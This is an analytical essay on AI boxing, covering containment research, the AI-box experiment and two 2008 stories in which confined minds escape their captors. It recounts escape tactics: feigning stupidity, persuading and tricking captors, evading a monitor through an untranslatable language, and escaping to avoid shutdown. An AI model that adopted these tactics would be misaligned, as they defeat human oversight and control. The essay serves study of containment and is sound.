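# Stories that cast humans as the confined intelligence facing slower captors

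## AI boxing and the idea of telling it from the inside

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, is the proposal to confine a powerful artificial intelligence and restrict its contact with the world so that people can study it or use it safely. Most discussion takes the viewpoint of the people outside the box, who built the AI and wonder whether it could get out. A small group of stories instead takes the viewpoint of the confined mind, which is humanity or another mind the reader comes to root for, and which thinks faster than its captors. The two central examples, both from 2008, are "That Alien Message" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, and "Crystal Nights" by the Australian novelist Greg Egan. Both bear on the old question of whether any box could hold a mind that outthinks its keepers.

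### What a box is for

The case for boxing starts from testing, because developers learn what a system can do, and what it tends to do, by running it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) point out that with a capable enough system, even the tests to find out whether testing is safe may be unsafe. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most mental tasks.) They say the container has to stop the AI from tampering with its surroundings. It also has to keep the researchers' observations trustworthy, because an AI that knows it is being tested has a reason to pass whether or not it deserves to.

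Babcock and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the space the game reserves for it. A capable AI might find the same bugs. To raise its score further, it might then look for flaws in the machine that runs the game and end up on an ordinary server, where it could discover that people and the internet exist. Nobody in the example has built anything malicious. Babcock and colleagues briefly take the AI's point of view when they remark that the bugs would be as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours.

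To be useful, a box must let the captive (the confined mind) show something to the captor (whoever built or runs the confinement). It therefore needs at least one channel, a path by which information or effects pass between the captive and the outside. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a system that leaks no information at all "impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because the captors would learn nothing from their captive. If the channel were so narrow that an AI could only answer a few multiple-choice questions, the AI would have a hard time talking its way out, but Babcock and colleagues expect that it would also be much less useful and much harder to study.

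*The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which Chalmers worked out a stricter design. The captors create the AI inside a simulated world, give it no information from outside, go slowly, and allow no "red pills", named after the pill in *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is fake. They may watch the AI, but it must not be able to detect their reactions, since a superintelligence could use those to persuade them to let it out. This kind of confinement, where the captive's whole world is a simulation and nobody tells it so, is a simulation box, and it is roughly the setting of both 2008 stories.

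*On Controllability of AI* cites a general consensus among researchers that nobody could successfully keep an AI boxed. The literature is fairly small, and the consensus concerns confining a powerful system for good, which is harder than confining it for the length of a test. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, asked readers to picture themselves locked in a house with slow-thinking masters outside, and he thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) quote Vinge and agree that confinement is impractical in the long run. They still want boxes for development, because lasting protection would have to come from the AI itself, either from its having learned human values or from its being willing to let people correct it, and developers will probably not get either right the first time.

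### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky used a game to test whether an AI could talk its way out of a box. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who had sole power to release it, in a private text chat of at least two hours. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March and would have received $10 if he had kept the AI in; David McFadzean played in July, for $20. Both let the AI out. Under the rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, the AI player may not use real-world bribes or threats, and a release obtained by a trick does not count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none, but has to keep talking. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people have also reported their games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. Tuxedage's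 *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, one in each role. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the whole thing uninteresting. Neither side may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree, because Yudkowsky thinks onlookers who read the winning argument would decide it could never have worked on them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to something a real AI might use, to some pressure peculiar to the two players, or to boredom. The game also leaves out precautions that a real gatekeeper could take. A commenter on one of these games suggested sleeping on the decision and then asking some other smart people. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. They show that some people who expected to keep the AI in let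 it out, even though a human was playing it.

### Turning the story round

Yudkowsky's page introduces the game with a short dialogue in which a doubter has only one real argument, that they cannot imagine anything an AI could say that would change their mind once it was made up. This is weak evidence, because the AI is assumed to be better at finding things to say than the person doing the imagining. But it is hard for a captor to do better, because picturing a cleverer mind's moves means coming up with them, which takes the same cleverness. So people tend to picture the AI trying something obvious and failing.

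The same person, locked in a cell and guarded by a slow and rather stupid jailer, would immediately think of plans, such as behaving well, hiding how much they understand, learning the jailer's habits, and asking for something small before something large. Planning is easier here, though the person is no smarter, because the problem has changed from predicting a superior to outwitting an inferior, which people feel they know how to do.

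This is the thinking behind the reversal, which means telling a boxing story so that the reader shares the captive's position, usually by making the captives human. It is a guess about how readers' imaginations work, with nothing firmer behind it than the way doubters talk, but it is a plausible guess. Three marks identify a reversal:

- The reader shares the captive's position.
- The captor is slower than the captive, or duller, or both.
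- The captive learns about the outside through a narrow channel.

"That Alien Message" is told from the viewpoint of a captive humanity, which thinks faster than its captors and receives one bit of information each second. "Crystal Nights" fits less well because its captives are evolved digital beings and its captor is a man. The AI-box experiment puts a human in the AI's role, but the gatekeeper thinks just as fast as the player, and the secrecy rule keeps everyone else from seeing the exchange from the AI's side.

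The drawback of this device is that readers who imagine themselves as the captive bring along human wants and a human confidence in untested plans. They may be too quick to believe those plans would work, just as doubters outside the box may have been too quick to dismiss them.

### Intuition pumps and how to test them

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories that work on people in this way "intuition pumps", meaning thought experiments built to draw out an intuitive judgement. He coined the term in 1980 to criticise John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. The reader is supposed to conclude that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. In the chapter *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman 1996), Dennett says that intuition pumps are "not arguments, they're stories". In a clip for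 Big Think, he compares them to Aesop's fables, which also come with a moral.

Dennett never meant the label "intuition pump" to dismiss thought experiments. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay that collects his remarks on the subject, traces a change of emphasis. In 1980 he treated the pump mainly as a way to persuade others of something the author already believes. By 2013 he was recommending pumps as tools for thinking, some excellent, some dubious and a few deceptive. He held that even a failed pump can teach something if its failure draws attention to a bad assumption. A reviewer in Times Higher Education thought the label still undersold the best thought experiments, which often rest on conceptual truths and demands of consistency that go deeper than a hunch.

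To tell good thought experiments from bad ones, Dennett borrowed a method from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined the story as a machine with knobs and turned each one to see whether the judgement survived. Hofstadter described the method in *The Mind's I*, the 1981 anthology he and Dennett edited, in reflections printed after Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs*. Thought experiments like Searle's have about five knobs, which control what the simulated mind is made of, how finely the simulation copies a brain, how big it is, what sort of creature runs it, and how fast that creature works.

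Hofstadter then adds a last setting, the point of view. Searle's reader identifies with the man in the room, who is our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed. Hardly anyone can identify with the Chinese speaker whom the man simulates by following rules, since her answers might come once in a century. In another version, a real woman's brain cells have stopped passing signals to each other, and a tiny, extremely fast demon keeps her brain going by carrying every signal across. Sympathy moves to the woman, although the structure of the case is much the same. If Hofstadter is right, speed affects whom a reader identifies with, quite apart from what it lets anybody do. A writer who makes the captive human and the captor take a century to answer therefore puts the reader on the captive's side before making any argument.

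Dennett applies the method to another example in a second Big Think clip. Greene and Cohen, in a paper on neuroscience and free will, imagine a man whom evil scientists have designed for a life of crime. They call him Mr. Puppet, have him kill somebody in a drug deal, and invite the reader to agree that he is not really responsible. They also say that the scientists' evil intent is irrelevant, so Dennett replaces the scientists with an indifferent environment. He then has the man kill a witness to his embezzlement instead, and renames him Captain Autonomy. The story loses most of its persuasive force. Dennett concludes only that the supposedly irrelevant details strongly affected the reader's judgment, not that Captain Autonomy is responsible.

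It is not always a bad sign when changing one feature of a story changes readers' judgement. If readers stop expecting the captives to escape once captor and captive think at the same speed, we learn that their expectation depended on the difference in speed. This becomes a problem when the judgement depends on a feature that real boxing would lack. Dennett also had a rule of thumb, quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and a universe run on somebody else's computer is far from reality. Williams and Barwich (2025) argue in *Science as Intuition Pump* that Dennett wanted people to revise their intuitions in light of scientific findings and never treat an intuition as the last word. Some of what the boxing stories suggest can be checked against evidence, because it concerns how much a mind can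 learn from data or do with extra time.

### Four claims in one story

A reader convinced by a role-reversal story has usually accepted four claims together, though some can be true without the others. A fast captive might learn nothing about the outside, and one that understood its captors perfectly might not want to leave.

The claim about speed is that a captive with enough thinking time between its captor's moves has a decisive advantage. The variable is the speed ratio, meaning how much time passes for the captive while one unit passes for the captor, and a conclusion that holds at a million to one may not hold at two to one. The claim about insight is that a clever enough mind can work out a great deal about its captors from very little data. One can test this by varying how much data arrives and how closely it relates to the captors.

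The claim about containment is that captors who keep a channel open for their own purposes will end up losing control of it. This is easy to believe when the guards are dull, so the natural change to the story is to make them careful, suspicious and numerous. The claim about motive is the easiest to miss. Human captives want to get out, and few readers ask why, because they would want the same. Casting humans as the captives therefore assumes that an AI would want to escape too. Putting a mind with quite different wants in the same cell may change the reader's conclusion more than changing its speed would.

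## "That Alien Message": humanity decodes its simulators

Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 May 2008. In the first half of the story, astronomers, codebreakers and physicists puzzle over strange data, and nobody tries to escape. Yudkowsky then breaks off to draw a moral about Einstein, and only afterwards makes it a story about a confined intelligence. By then the reader has long been on the side of the captives, who are the whole human race.

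### The stars begin to flicker

In the story, gene selection has raised Earth's average IQ to 140 on our scale. One person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, compared with one in a million in our world, and children learn calculus in sixth grade. Albert Einstein lived there too and made roughly the same discoveries, but they no longer seem exceptional because several living physicists have made breakthroughs just as big.

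One day some of the stars start to change brightness, one at a time, 1,005 milliseconds apart. The stars lie all over the galaxy, so for their light to reach Earth at such even intervals, the changes must have happened up to thousands of years apart. Telescopes in high orbit record less even intervals, because the timing is right only on Earth.

Each star that changes brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256, and the stars' positions show no pattern. The changes form a string of brights and dims, one bit per second, and everyone first thinks it must be a message in binary.

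A few careful and respected thinkers object on their blogs. They argue that anyone who can make stars flicker has easier ways to get in touch, such as a big flashlight, and that calling the flicker a message assumes a lot about what lies behind it. They agree that something like intelligence is probably involved, but say that covers a very wide range of possibilities. Nobody refutes them, but most people keep working on the bits.

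### From bits to a picture

The decoders notice almost at once that the data repeat themselves. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, and the third differs from the second in only 9. Two random groups would differ in about 16 places, or in about 12 if three-quarters of the bits were bright, as in the first 16. So the senders, if there are any, have not compressed their data. This helps the decoders, since well-compressed data look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the scheme. Within each group, some 8-bit patterns turn up more often than others, but only when the decoders divide the group into exact quarters. A group therefore seems to consist of four 8-bit numbers.

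About five hours in, at bit 16,385, the pattern nearly starts again. Group 513 begins there and differs from group 1 in 6 bits, while group 2 differs from group 1 in 7. A picture sent row by row would produce this pattern, because each cell resembles both the next cell in its row and the cell directly below, which arrives one full row later. People conclude that the message is a flat picture 512 cells wide. The four numbers in each cell would be colours, and the senders would have four kinds of colour receptor where humans have three.

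The data soon conflict with this guess. In an ordinary picture, the average difference between two cells should depend only on how far apart they are, so for cells h columns and v rows apart it should grow with √(h² + v²). In these data, neighbours along a row are on average more alike than neighbours in a column, although the first few groups lean the other way and it takes many cells to see the pattern. The decoders also test which bits still depend on one another after accounting for neighbouring values, and they find that the colours play a part in that dependence. The numbers therefore can't just record how surfaces reflect light.

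The decoders also find a way to turn each 8-bit group into a whole number from −64 to 191 that makes neighbouring cells as similar as possible. The encoding is regular, though not the first one a human would think of, and later bits keep confirming it.

The stars stop after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half after they began. The data fill 256 rows of cells and total roughly half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph.

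Years later, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, much as a photograph is a projection of objects in three dimensions. Three of the five dimensions behave differently from the other two, hence the story's term "3+2". The other theory is that the grid is a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change step by step, all following the same fixed rule based on their neighbours. People have run candidate rules on the largest computers available and decoded nothing.

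The inference to five dimensions is the biggest jump in the first half. The difference between rows and columns is a good reason to give up on an ordinary flat picture, and it fits a space whose dimensions are not all alike. But Yudkowsky doesn't show how anyone gets from there to five dimensions instead of four or six. He writes "Years pass" and then presents the theory.

### Testing theories on rows nobody has seen

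Someone on a planet full of clever people can always build a theory complicated enough to reproduce all four million bits. Such a theory may overfit, meaning that it fits chance features of the data as well as the rule behind them and so predicts new data badly.

The scientists in the story guard against overfitting by occasionally gathering especially brilliant students who have never seen the sequence and showing them only the first 32 of the 256 rows. The students build whatever theory they like and then try to predict the other 224. A theory that has merely memorised the first 32 rows will fail this test, which is also why machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data. Groups of students keep reinventing both of the leading theories, and nobody comes up with a better one. Complicated theories that fit the whole grid also exist, but everyone knows that they are probably worthless.

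But one of the two theories that pass this test is wrong. Ten years after the first grid, the stars flicker again, and the first 128 bits, or four cells, are enough to show which one. The new cells fit small movements of the objects in the 3+2 space and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. Holding back rows from a grid protects against memorising that grid, but the scientists need a second frame to rule out a theory that describes the first one well and is mistaken about what it is a picture of.

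After this the physicists can work on how the objects move. One snapshot gives positions, a second gives velocities, and a third gives acceleration, the second derivative of position. The best equations for the second grid come from a group of physicists who isolated themselves, looked at only its first 32 rows, and found equations that seemed elegant to them and also predicted the other 224. Other groups have equations that match the data more closely, but only in hindsight. When the third grid arrives after another ten years, its information about acceleration forces a major revision. The fourth changes little, because third derivatives don't seem to matter in this physics. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected.

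Seven grids contain about 29 million bits, from which humanity has worked out a mechanics for another universe. The mechanics is still incomplete because its equations are not enough to make a universe, and a small industry is trying to guess the missing laws.

### The hardware that melts

At this point Yudkowsky mentions in brackets that nobody on this Earth can build a very powerful AI, because the computers melt every time anyone tries. He says this isn't really important to the story, but that he needs it to keep people around in the flesh for seventy years. Otherwise a civilisation this able would presumably build a superintelligence to do the rest of the decoding, and the story would lose its human characters.

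The device also keeps the captives at a human level, so an AI in their place might well do better. But it leaves a hole in the plot, because these people later conclude that they live inside somebody's computer, yet never ask who or what keeps melting their own machines.

Yudkowsky then argues that Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of making efficient use of his sensory data. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He grants that there is a limit to what finite data can reveal, but he objects to people who assume it is close to what they could manage themselves. He places it far above anything the physicists in his story have done.

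### The lesson in "rock"

The first half describes "people" and "physicists" studying the stars, but when the story resumes, the narrator calls humanity "us". Millennia have passed, and the frames show creatures that push objects around with some of their tentacles and make signs with others. They are trying to teach humanity to say "rock".

Humanity concludes that the senders have vastly underestimated it, and guesses from this that they are not very bright. Such dim beings seem dangerous with so much power over the stars. Evolutionary psychologists work out how these creatures could have built a technological civilisation. They settle on a species that reproduces asexually, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content, and whose geniuses might be about as smart as human undergraduates. The physics of the senders' 3+2 universe seems to allow far more powerful computers than ours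 does, and humanity becomes reasonably certain that its own universe is a simulation running on one of them. It decides not to look for bugs in the simulation, for fear of accidentally shutting itself down. It will have to persuade the aliens to let it out, and it plans to pretend to be stupid in the meantime.

A million years later, the aliens explain how to signal back. By then most of humanity is in cryonic suspension, and a crew of nine cloned geniuses runs the Earth. Another hundred million people are born into that crew, grow old and go into suspension before anyone can start carrying out plans made ages ago.

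In about thirty alien minutes, humanity learns the aliens' psychology and talks them into giving it access to their version of the internet. It spends another five working out how the network operates. It reads their physics papers and learns more from the experiments than the aliens did. Then it tricks one of them into carrying out the physical step it can't do itself, which lets it act in their world with its own tools. Three alien days have passed since the aliens began speaking to humanity, or half a billion years on Earth. The aliens never suspect anything, and Yudkowsky doesn't say what becomes of them.

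### When readers notice

"That Alien Message" does not state in its first half that it is a story about AI. There are hints, such as a remark that the message may come "from beyond the Matrix", and the passage about melting hardware does mention AI. The clearest hint comes late, when humanity begins to plan how to get "out of the box".

Early commenters on *That Alien Message* reacted to it in different ways. One reader spent half the story wondering what the point was, then was "completely caught off guard" by the end, and another described much the same experience, at least until about halfway. Someone new to the blog asked whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI. Another commenter answered that this was close, but that the people in the story had only a fraction of the intelligence and speed of even an early AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. One reader thought halfway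 through that the story was a summary of Stanisław Lem's *His Master's Voice*, a novel in which scientists also try to decode a message from the stars. A reader who already agreed with Yudkowsky about AI boxing said the story had made the matter clearer.

Halfway through the story, Yudkowsky quotes sceptics who tell him that there is a theoretical limit on how much anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. In the last paragraph, the aliens' "primitive equivalents of rationalists" say nearly the same thing, so readers who agreed with the objection find that they share the captors' view.

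### An essay about Einstein

The story is more about evidence than confinement because Yudkowsky wrote it near the end of a long blog series on quantum mechanics, in which he argued that physicists had misjudged the evidence for decades. His June 2008 guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, lists the story under "Rationality and Science". His summary there is about Einstein and the efficient use of evidence, and doesn't mention AI or an escape.

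In the previous day's essay, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein arrived at general relativity with almost no experimental data because he had studied the known laws of physics, learned what physical laws tend to be like, and so narrowed the possibilities for the next one. Yudkowsky then imagines an Earth where nobody did that. Its physicists keep adding corrections to Newton's theory until somebody unifies the corrections, then insist that "not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence" could have found the answer from Mercury's orbit alone. (A Bayesian reasoner adjusts the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in.) The next day's story is in effect a reply to them. In the essay, Yudkowsky also guesses that at least six thousand potential Einsteins are alive today, or one person in a million. At the story's rate of one in a thousand, there would be six million.

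People remember the thinkers who reached the truth first on very little evidence, but in *Einstein's Speed* Yudkowsky warns readers never to forget the famous cases where armchair reasoning failed. The story leaves out this warning. One theory in it does fail, but by then people have already proposed the correct one.

The day after the story appeared, Yudkowsky published *My Childhood Role Model*, in which he explains why he made the captives human. If he had shown a superintelligence in a box looking through a webcam, he thinks, readers would have asked how it could make sense of a two-dimensional picture. They would have imagined a "ghost in a box" that knows only what somebody has told it, and would never have applied their own creativity to the problem. When a civilisation of physicists faces the same problem, readers start solving it themselves. His stated reason for the reversal is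 to get readers to credit the captive with insight, and he doesn't mention making escape seem easier.

He also asks whether a single superintelligence could do the work of a whole civilisation. He says the decoding steps are the ones that occurred to him when he first tried the problem, while writing the story. And if an important insight takes five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 of them, though he admits that humans can't use themselves so efficiently. The decoding steps are weaker evidence than he suggests, because he made up the data as well as the solution. He could decide what the grid showed and then place the clues, which nobody can do with a real signal. The same essay makes a good case against taking imagined superintelligences too seriously, because when people picture what one would say, "it is only your own mind talking".

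According to the Alignment Forum page *Original Sequences*, Yudkowsky wrote these essays between 2006 and 2009, and many of them went into a 2015 ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The summaries of LessWrong's *Rationality Reading Group* list the story as number 253, in a part called "Science and Rationality", still between the same two essays.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky never sets the story out as an argument, but it is possible to do so:

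1. A small amount of data can contain enough information to reveal the physics of the world it comes from.
2. A capable enough civilisation can extract that information.
3. A civilisation that thinks much faster than its captors has time to do this, and to make plans, before they act.
4. It can build a model of its captors that is good enough to predict and persuade them.
5. The captors leave open, or can be talked into opening, some channel through which it can act on their world.

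If all five are true, the captive can escape before the captors realise anything is wrong. The reader then has to put an AI in humanity's place to reach a conclusion about AI.

The story makes its best case for the first two premises, because the reader can follow most of the steps and check them. Those premises may also be stronger than the argument needs. One commenter pointed out that an AI with even read-only access to the internet would have all of humanity's knowledge and wouldn't need to work things out from a few webcam frames. Today's language models are closer to that position than to humanity's in the story, since developers train them on vast amounts of human writing.

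The story stipulates its premise about time. Readers know early on that the grids come ten years apart, but they don't learn what that means for the aliens until the last few paragraphs.

The story moves fastest when humanity models its captors. Working out what would persuade the aliens is a different problem from working out how objects in their world move, but Yudkowsky covers it in only a few paragraphs. The first step is also shaky. Humanity decides the aliens are dim because they begin with "rock", and the guess is right because Yudkowsky wrote them that way. But parents begin with words like that too, and a human laboratory might well do the same with a newly made mind whose abilities it didn't know. A simple lesson reflects what the teacher expects of the pupil, and is much weaker evidence about how clever the teacher is. The careful thinkers who objected to the word "message" would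 surely have pointed this out, but no doubters appear in the second half.

The captors largely open the channel themselves. For a million years humanity understands a great deal but cannot act on it, because the stars carry information in only one direction. The aliens then provide a way to reply and later grant access to their network, and one of them unknowingly does the physical work. If they had refused either the reply or the network access, humanity would have been left with the simulation bugs it was afraid to touch. The story therefore supports the claim that captors who want to talk to their captive will be tempted to open the channel a little further each time. It gives little support to the broader idea that intelligence alone can break any box.

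The story also depends on the captive wanting to leave, which is not one of the five premises. Yudkowsky hardly argues for this in 2008. Humanity notes that the aliens are powerful and stupid, and a few lines later it is planning its escape.

### The 2024 animation

In September 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version. Arthur Frost adapted the text substantially, and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The video keeps the puzzle almost intact, including the groups of 32 bits, the near-repeat after 16,384 stars and the students who see only 32 rows. Instead of giving people an average IQ of 140, it describes them as "a fair bit smarter" than we are.

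Frost also drops the melting hardware and the essay in the middle. Older characters instead explain to the children of their world how anyone could learn so much from four pictures. They say that mathematicians had already invented most of the mathematics needed, and that each bit can at most halve one's uncertainty, but four grids contain about sixteen million bits. Frost also adds some sceptics, who find it crazy to infer another reality from half a picture. The physicists reply that a theory that has predicted the data better so far will probably continue to do so. That is a sensible answer, although they could have said the same of the automaton theory until the second grid.

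The timetable is much shorter than in the original. The aliens teach humanity their word for "rock" after about a thousand years and a hundred or so frames, and humanity can answer two thousand years later instead of a million. By the time humanity has free access to the aliens' network, it has worked for a million years in total, or barely three hours of their time. The aliens need three more days to make what humanity has designed.

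The largest change to the argument is that humanity now has a stated reason to leave. The narrator points out that the aliens could deliberately switch off the simulation, so people will be in danger as long as they remain inside it. This reason supplies much of what the 2008 text left out, and it doesn't depend on a special human taste for freedom, since almost any captive with plans for the future would have some reason to avoid being switched off.

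The animation's script invites viewers to imagine themselves as the characters just before it switches from "they" to "we"; the original makes the same switch without comment. The script also drops the closing joke about the aliens' rationalists, in which the captors voice the sceptics' own objection. It never mentions AI, which the original brings up in an aside about the hardware, so viewers who don't already know what the story is about have to work it out themselves.

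## "Crystal Nights": evolved minds leave their creator

Egan's *Crystal Nights* follows the captor, Daniel Cliff, throughout. Cliff is a billionaire who made his first fortune from a social network for babies and toddlers, and he wants to be the first to create conscious, human-level AI. The story appeared in the April 2008 issue of *Interzone*, some weeks before "That Alien Message", so Egan can't have been answering Yudkowsky, and there is no sign that Yudkowsky was answering Egan.

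Cliff has sole control of a new kind of processor, a crystal five centimetres square that computes with light. It is so fast that the first expert to test it wonders whether the building is full of networked machines. Cliff uses one of these crystals to run Sapphire, a simulated planet that confines its inhabitants, the crab-like Phites. At full speed, the Phites can think millions of times faster than Cliff, too fast for him to watch, and he spends the story looking for ways to steer them.

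### Selection by extinction

Neither Cliff nor Lucien Crace, who runs the project for him, knows how to program a mind, so they try to breed one. Their creatures, called Phites, are made of beads, simple units that they can see and rearrange. Two parents make a child by pooling their spare beads and sculpting an infant. A Phite can also study another's body and copy what it finds. Some blue Phites cut open a living pink one, learn how it breathes in thin air, and let it go. Cliff is impressed and decides to keep both kinds. Crace instantly deletes the other ten million Phites, and Cliff feels no guilt because he thinks no extinction in history can have been less painful.

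After about two years of this, the Phites use tools, grow crops and are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees, but they have no language. Cliff and Crace decide to make language a matter of survival. They blight the main food crops and then introduce foods that are hard to get, such as a plant that needs complicated processing or a clever and vicious prey animal. Group after group starves. Cliff considers making starvation quicker, but gives up the idea when Crace points out that the long hunger motivates them. Hundreds of millions of tribes die before the Phites begin to talk.

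Cliff then reads an alphabetical list of what the Phites talk about. The only entry under G is grief. He looks at what Phites say after the death of a child, a parent or a friend, and tells Crace that there will be no more death. This is the most decent thing he does in the story, and it takes away his main method of control. Crace sees this at once and asks how they can shape the Phites if they can't choose which ones live.

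### Immortality without children

A growing population of immortals would soon fill any number of crystals, so Cliff cuts the Phites' fertility to zero. He plans to keep it there until they understand the outside world well enough to design new hardware and move into it. Infertility saves space and gives the Phites a reason to do the work he wants from them. He also keeps food scarce so that none of them can stay idle for centuries.

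The end of death puzzles and pleases the Phites, but they never get used to the end of birth. Couples go on sculpting infants that don't come to life, even after Cliff alters their instincts so that pooling the beads ought to satisfy them. Some kill themselves. Cliff's sympathy is limited, since he expects their children to fill the galaxy one day if they stop delaying. He doesn't notice that he has made escaping the world he controls the only way for the Phites to have children, which they want more than anything.

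### The Thought Police and the new language

Cliff can no longer select Phites, so he selects their ideas instead. Crace's team spends eighteen months writing software that Crace calls the Thought Police, which runs on its own crystal. It monitors what the Phites say to each other, promoting some ideas and hindering others. Writing, mathematics and science spread further than laments for the old life, and Sapphire soon has its own equivalents of Euclid and Newton. When a situation becomes too delicate, the software freezes Sapphire and notifies Cliff. This is a fairly sensible way to supervise fast minds, because a fast machine monitors them and the slower human can pause them whenever he needs to think.

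But the software depends on interpreting what the Phites are saying. Cliff wants them to study and improve their own brains, and the Thought Police promote the idea so well that a "boost" spreads across the planet. The boosted Phites adopt a dense new language that the software can't translate. Cliff suggests slowing them down to give it more time, but Crace has already frozen them, and the software has been working for an hour with a whole crystal to itself. Cliff hires a dozen more linguists, but after six months they have made no progress.

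Egan gives several reasons why the Phites' new language is hard for humans to understand. The old language was simple, and its words corresponded closely to visible behaviour. The new one is abstract, and humans may have no equivalent for half of its concepts. Crace's team can see every change the Phites have made to their brains, but working out a language from a brain's structure generally takes more computation than anyone can do. The inventors of the boost also left no theory behind. They tried thousands of small changes on each other, guided by how each one felt, and wrote down almost none of it.

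Freezing the captives gives the captors as much time as they like, but that only helps if they can use it to make progress. Nobody shows that Cliff couldn't make progress. He stops after six months because similar technologies are about to appear and his own crystal is heading for the market. He has just licensed the crystal to raise cash, so he is partly responsible for the deadline.

Cliff settles for a workaround that lets the captors listen in. Crace's team adjusts the Thought Police so that about a quarter of the Phites refuse the boost and the boosted want to keep these traditionalists informed in the old language. Cliff still never hears what the boosted discuss only among themselves in the new language. He dislikes relying on a simplified version of the Phites' ideas, but it doesn't seem to occur to him that the boosted might leave things out on purpose.

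### The informant

Cliff would rather have a contact inside the Phites' world. A boosted Phite, whom Cliff's software names Primo, builds a computer and tells some friends that such a machine might one day contain a world. Cliff visits him in a borrowed Phite body, explains that he built the machine that contains Primo's world, and proves it by turning the rain on and off.

Before he accepts this, Primo says a few words in the boosted language. Cliff can't tell whether they are a joke, an insult or a test, so he carries on as if they didn't matter. If they were a test, Primo has learned that his creator can't follow the new language. Cliff more or less confirms this later, when he says that he can see and hear everything in Sapphire but needs somebody to make sense of it for him. The scene ends before Primo agrees to anything, though he later sends reports.

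### The laboratory and the exit

Cliff leaves a black monolith on Sapphire's moon for the Phites to find. From inside it they can operate the Play Pen, a real vacuum chamber in the basement of his San Francisco tower, equipped with lasers, fifty thousand movable microscope tips and samples of all the stable elements. This gives them their first way to act on the outside world. The three crystals stand a few centimetres from the chamber because a longer signal path would delay the Phites. For the same reason, Cliff forbids Crace to slow Sapphire down during the experiments, giving up the safeguard he has relied on most.

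Almost nobody on the outside can follow what happens next. Crace has six atomic physicists, and the Phites have about a thousand times as many. Primo can make himself invisible and go anywhere, but he reports that he has trouble understanding much of what he hears beyond the gist, which is that a very fast computer will somehow help with the fertility problem. Cliff is still protected by the automatic Thought Police, who would stop any Phites who tried to upload themselves through the link to the Play Pen and would call in experts if anyone began a fusion experiment. When the Phites start probing the chamber's surroundings with radiation, Cliff checks that the levels are too low to damage the crystals and lets them continue. By evening he is proud of them and is planning their next task, which is to repay their debt by learning enough human biology to upload him and make him immortal.

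Cliff is in the lift, on his way down to stand beside the Play Pen, when Crace calls to tell him to get to the helicopter. Then the basement explodes, and Cliff wakes in hospital with burns to sixty per cent of his body. His physicists tentatively conclude that the Phites made a pocket universe by setting off a small burst of cosmic inflation, the very rapid expansion that many cosmologists think our universe went through at its start. The Phites pulled the crystals and the Play Pen into it, apparently including the crystal that ran the Thought Police, and the opening shrank until it was smaller than an atom and fell through the Earth. The physicists disagree about whether the Phites can live there. Without power they are effectively dead, but they may have built machines that will protect the crystals while they sleep until the first stars shine.

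Cliff's safeguards covered minds escaping as data and experiments that might blow up the building, but nobody had considered that the hardware could leave. The escape is poor evidence about confining real AI, because Egan invented the physics and could have invented another way out if Cliff had blocked this one. The earlier steps need no new physics, and a real developer could repeat them. Cliff loses the ability to read what his captives say, accepts summaries instead, and then stops slowing them down because he is in a hurry.

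Cliff is sure that Primo betrayed him, but Egan leaves open whether Primo hid the plan or didn't understand it. Crace comes to the hospital to resign. He is going into particle physics, not to a rival as Cliff assumes, and he expects that a private universe will eventually cost no more than a private island. Left alone with his painkillers, Cliff dreams of a universe of his own, and his last thought is that he will need some workers in there.

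### Dehghani's objections and Primo's questions

Before Crace, Cliff's first choice to run the project was Julie Dehghani, the expert who tests the crystal in the opening scene. She doubts that raw speed will get anyone to a conscious machine, since what she lacks is insight, but her main objection is moral. She tells him that evolution works by failure and death, and that an enormous number of creatures that could suffer lived and died on the way to human beings. Cliff replies that it would be her job to minimise the suffering, and asks whether she isn't grateful to exist despite what her ancestors went through. She is, but nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and humans could not have come into existence any other way. Cliff would be choosing to inflict it, when he could wait until somebody understood minds well enough to build one directly.

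Her answer seems right, and his question has a further problem, since he can ask only the survivors. The starved tribes of Sapphire never get to say whether it was worth it, so the survivors' gratitude can't settle the matter.

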